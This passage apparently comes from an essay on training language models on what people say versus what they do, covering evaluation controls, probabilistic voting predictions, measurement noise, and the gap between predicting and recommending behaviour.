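| Each statement with a random other person's conduct | Its average size |
| Each statement with the same person's conduct | Whose statements to trust |
| The same pairs, plus recordings of the calls | Whether voice helps too |

The third row is the most important control. Shuffling keeps *s* and *p* the same but destroys the information about *a* and *b*. If the model does equally well with shuffled and genuine pairs, it has learned only to correct the average. Asano and colleagues used a similar control when they gave their model another participant's choices.

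The model should predict the probability that each person will vote rather than answer "will vote" or "won't vote". In New Jersey, 46 percent of those who said they would vote turned out, compared with 29 percent of those who said they wouldn't. Since both figures are below half, the best single guess was "won't vote" for everyone, and a yes-or-no score would have hidden the difference between the two groups. The test should also compare the model with a simple formula based on past voting, and with human callers.

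A model that succeeds on one election might have learned only that Americans exaggerate their plans to vote, so researchers should also test it on behavior missing from its training data, such as recycling or paying fares. The tests should include cases where people did what they said and cases where they behaved better than they said, as LaPiere's hotel owners did. Otherwise, a model could score well by always predicting that people will behave worse than they say. All the records should be new, so that the results can't have been in the model's training data.

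The measure of conduct must also be reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with human raters' scores of it. The scores were so noisy that even a perfect self-description could have correlated with them at only .55 to .78, depending on the trait. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the actual correlation was −.14, so noise alone could not explain the mismatch. In a study that recorded each person's conduct only once, such noise could easily look like hypocrisy.

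### Whether to follow words or deeds

A model needs different information to predict what people will do than to recommend what they should do. When nobody was watching, staff in the São Paulo hospital cleaned their hands about 40 percent of the times they should have. Someone estimating how infections will spread there should use that figure. But if a nurse asks a model what to do before touching a patient, it should tell her to clean her hands rather than describe what her colleagues usually do.

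Models trained on conduct may pick up people's failings. This is most serious when an organisation turns predictions directly into decisions. A model trained on which job applicants employers called back would learn how rarely employers call people with criminal records. That is useful to a researcher studying discrimination, but a company that used the same predictions to choose whom to interview would repeat the pattern.

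Training on statements alone also gives the model a false picture of people. GPT-4 predicted too much generosity, and simulated customers were too polite. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar problem with digital twins, which are models set up to answer as particular people would. The twins were much more accurate about the definitions of various fees than the real consumers were, and their opinions on regulation followed their politics more closely. A regulator who tested a fee notice on them might wrongly conclude that the public would understand it.

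Training a model to be less biased or more rational may make it a better adviser, but *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points out that it can also make the model less useful for simulating people when the researcher wants to study their biases.

The false picture seems the harder of the two worries to avoid by careful use, because no instruction can supply facts about conduct that the training data left out. But a developer can train a model on accurate records of conduct and still teach it not to recommend everything it predicts. The models that were asked about reporting crimes already gave different answers about what is right and about what people do.

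Keeping the tasks separate doesn't settle what a model should recommend. Stated norms are not always a better guide than conduct, though they are an obvious starting point. A model that based its advice on the letters LaPiere received would tell hotels to turn Chinese guests away, while one that followed the owners' conduct would tell them to offer a room. Choosing between the two requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the letters or the visits.

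Good advice often depends on knowing both what people say and what they do. If a woman says she wants to save more money, her words show her goal, and records of other people's savings show how often such plans fail. A model that had learned only from statements might tell her to save whatever is left at the end of the month, while one that had also learned from people's behavior could suggest a transfer to savings on payday, before she can spend the money.
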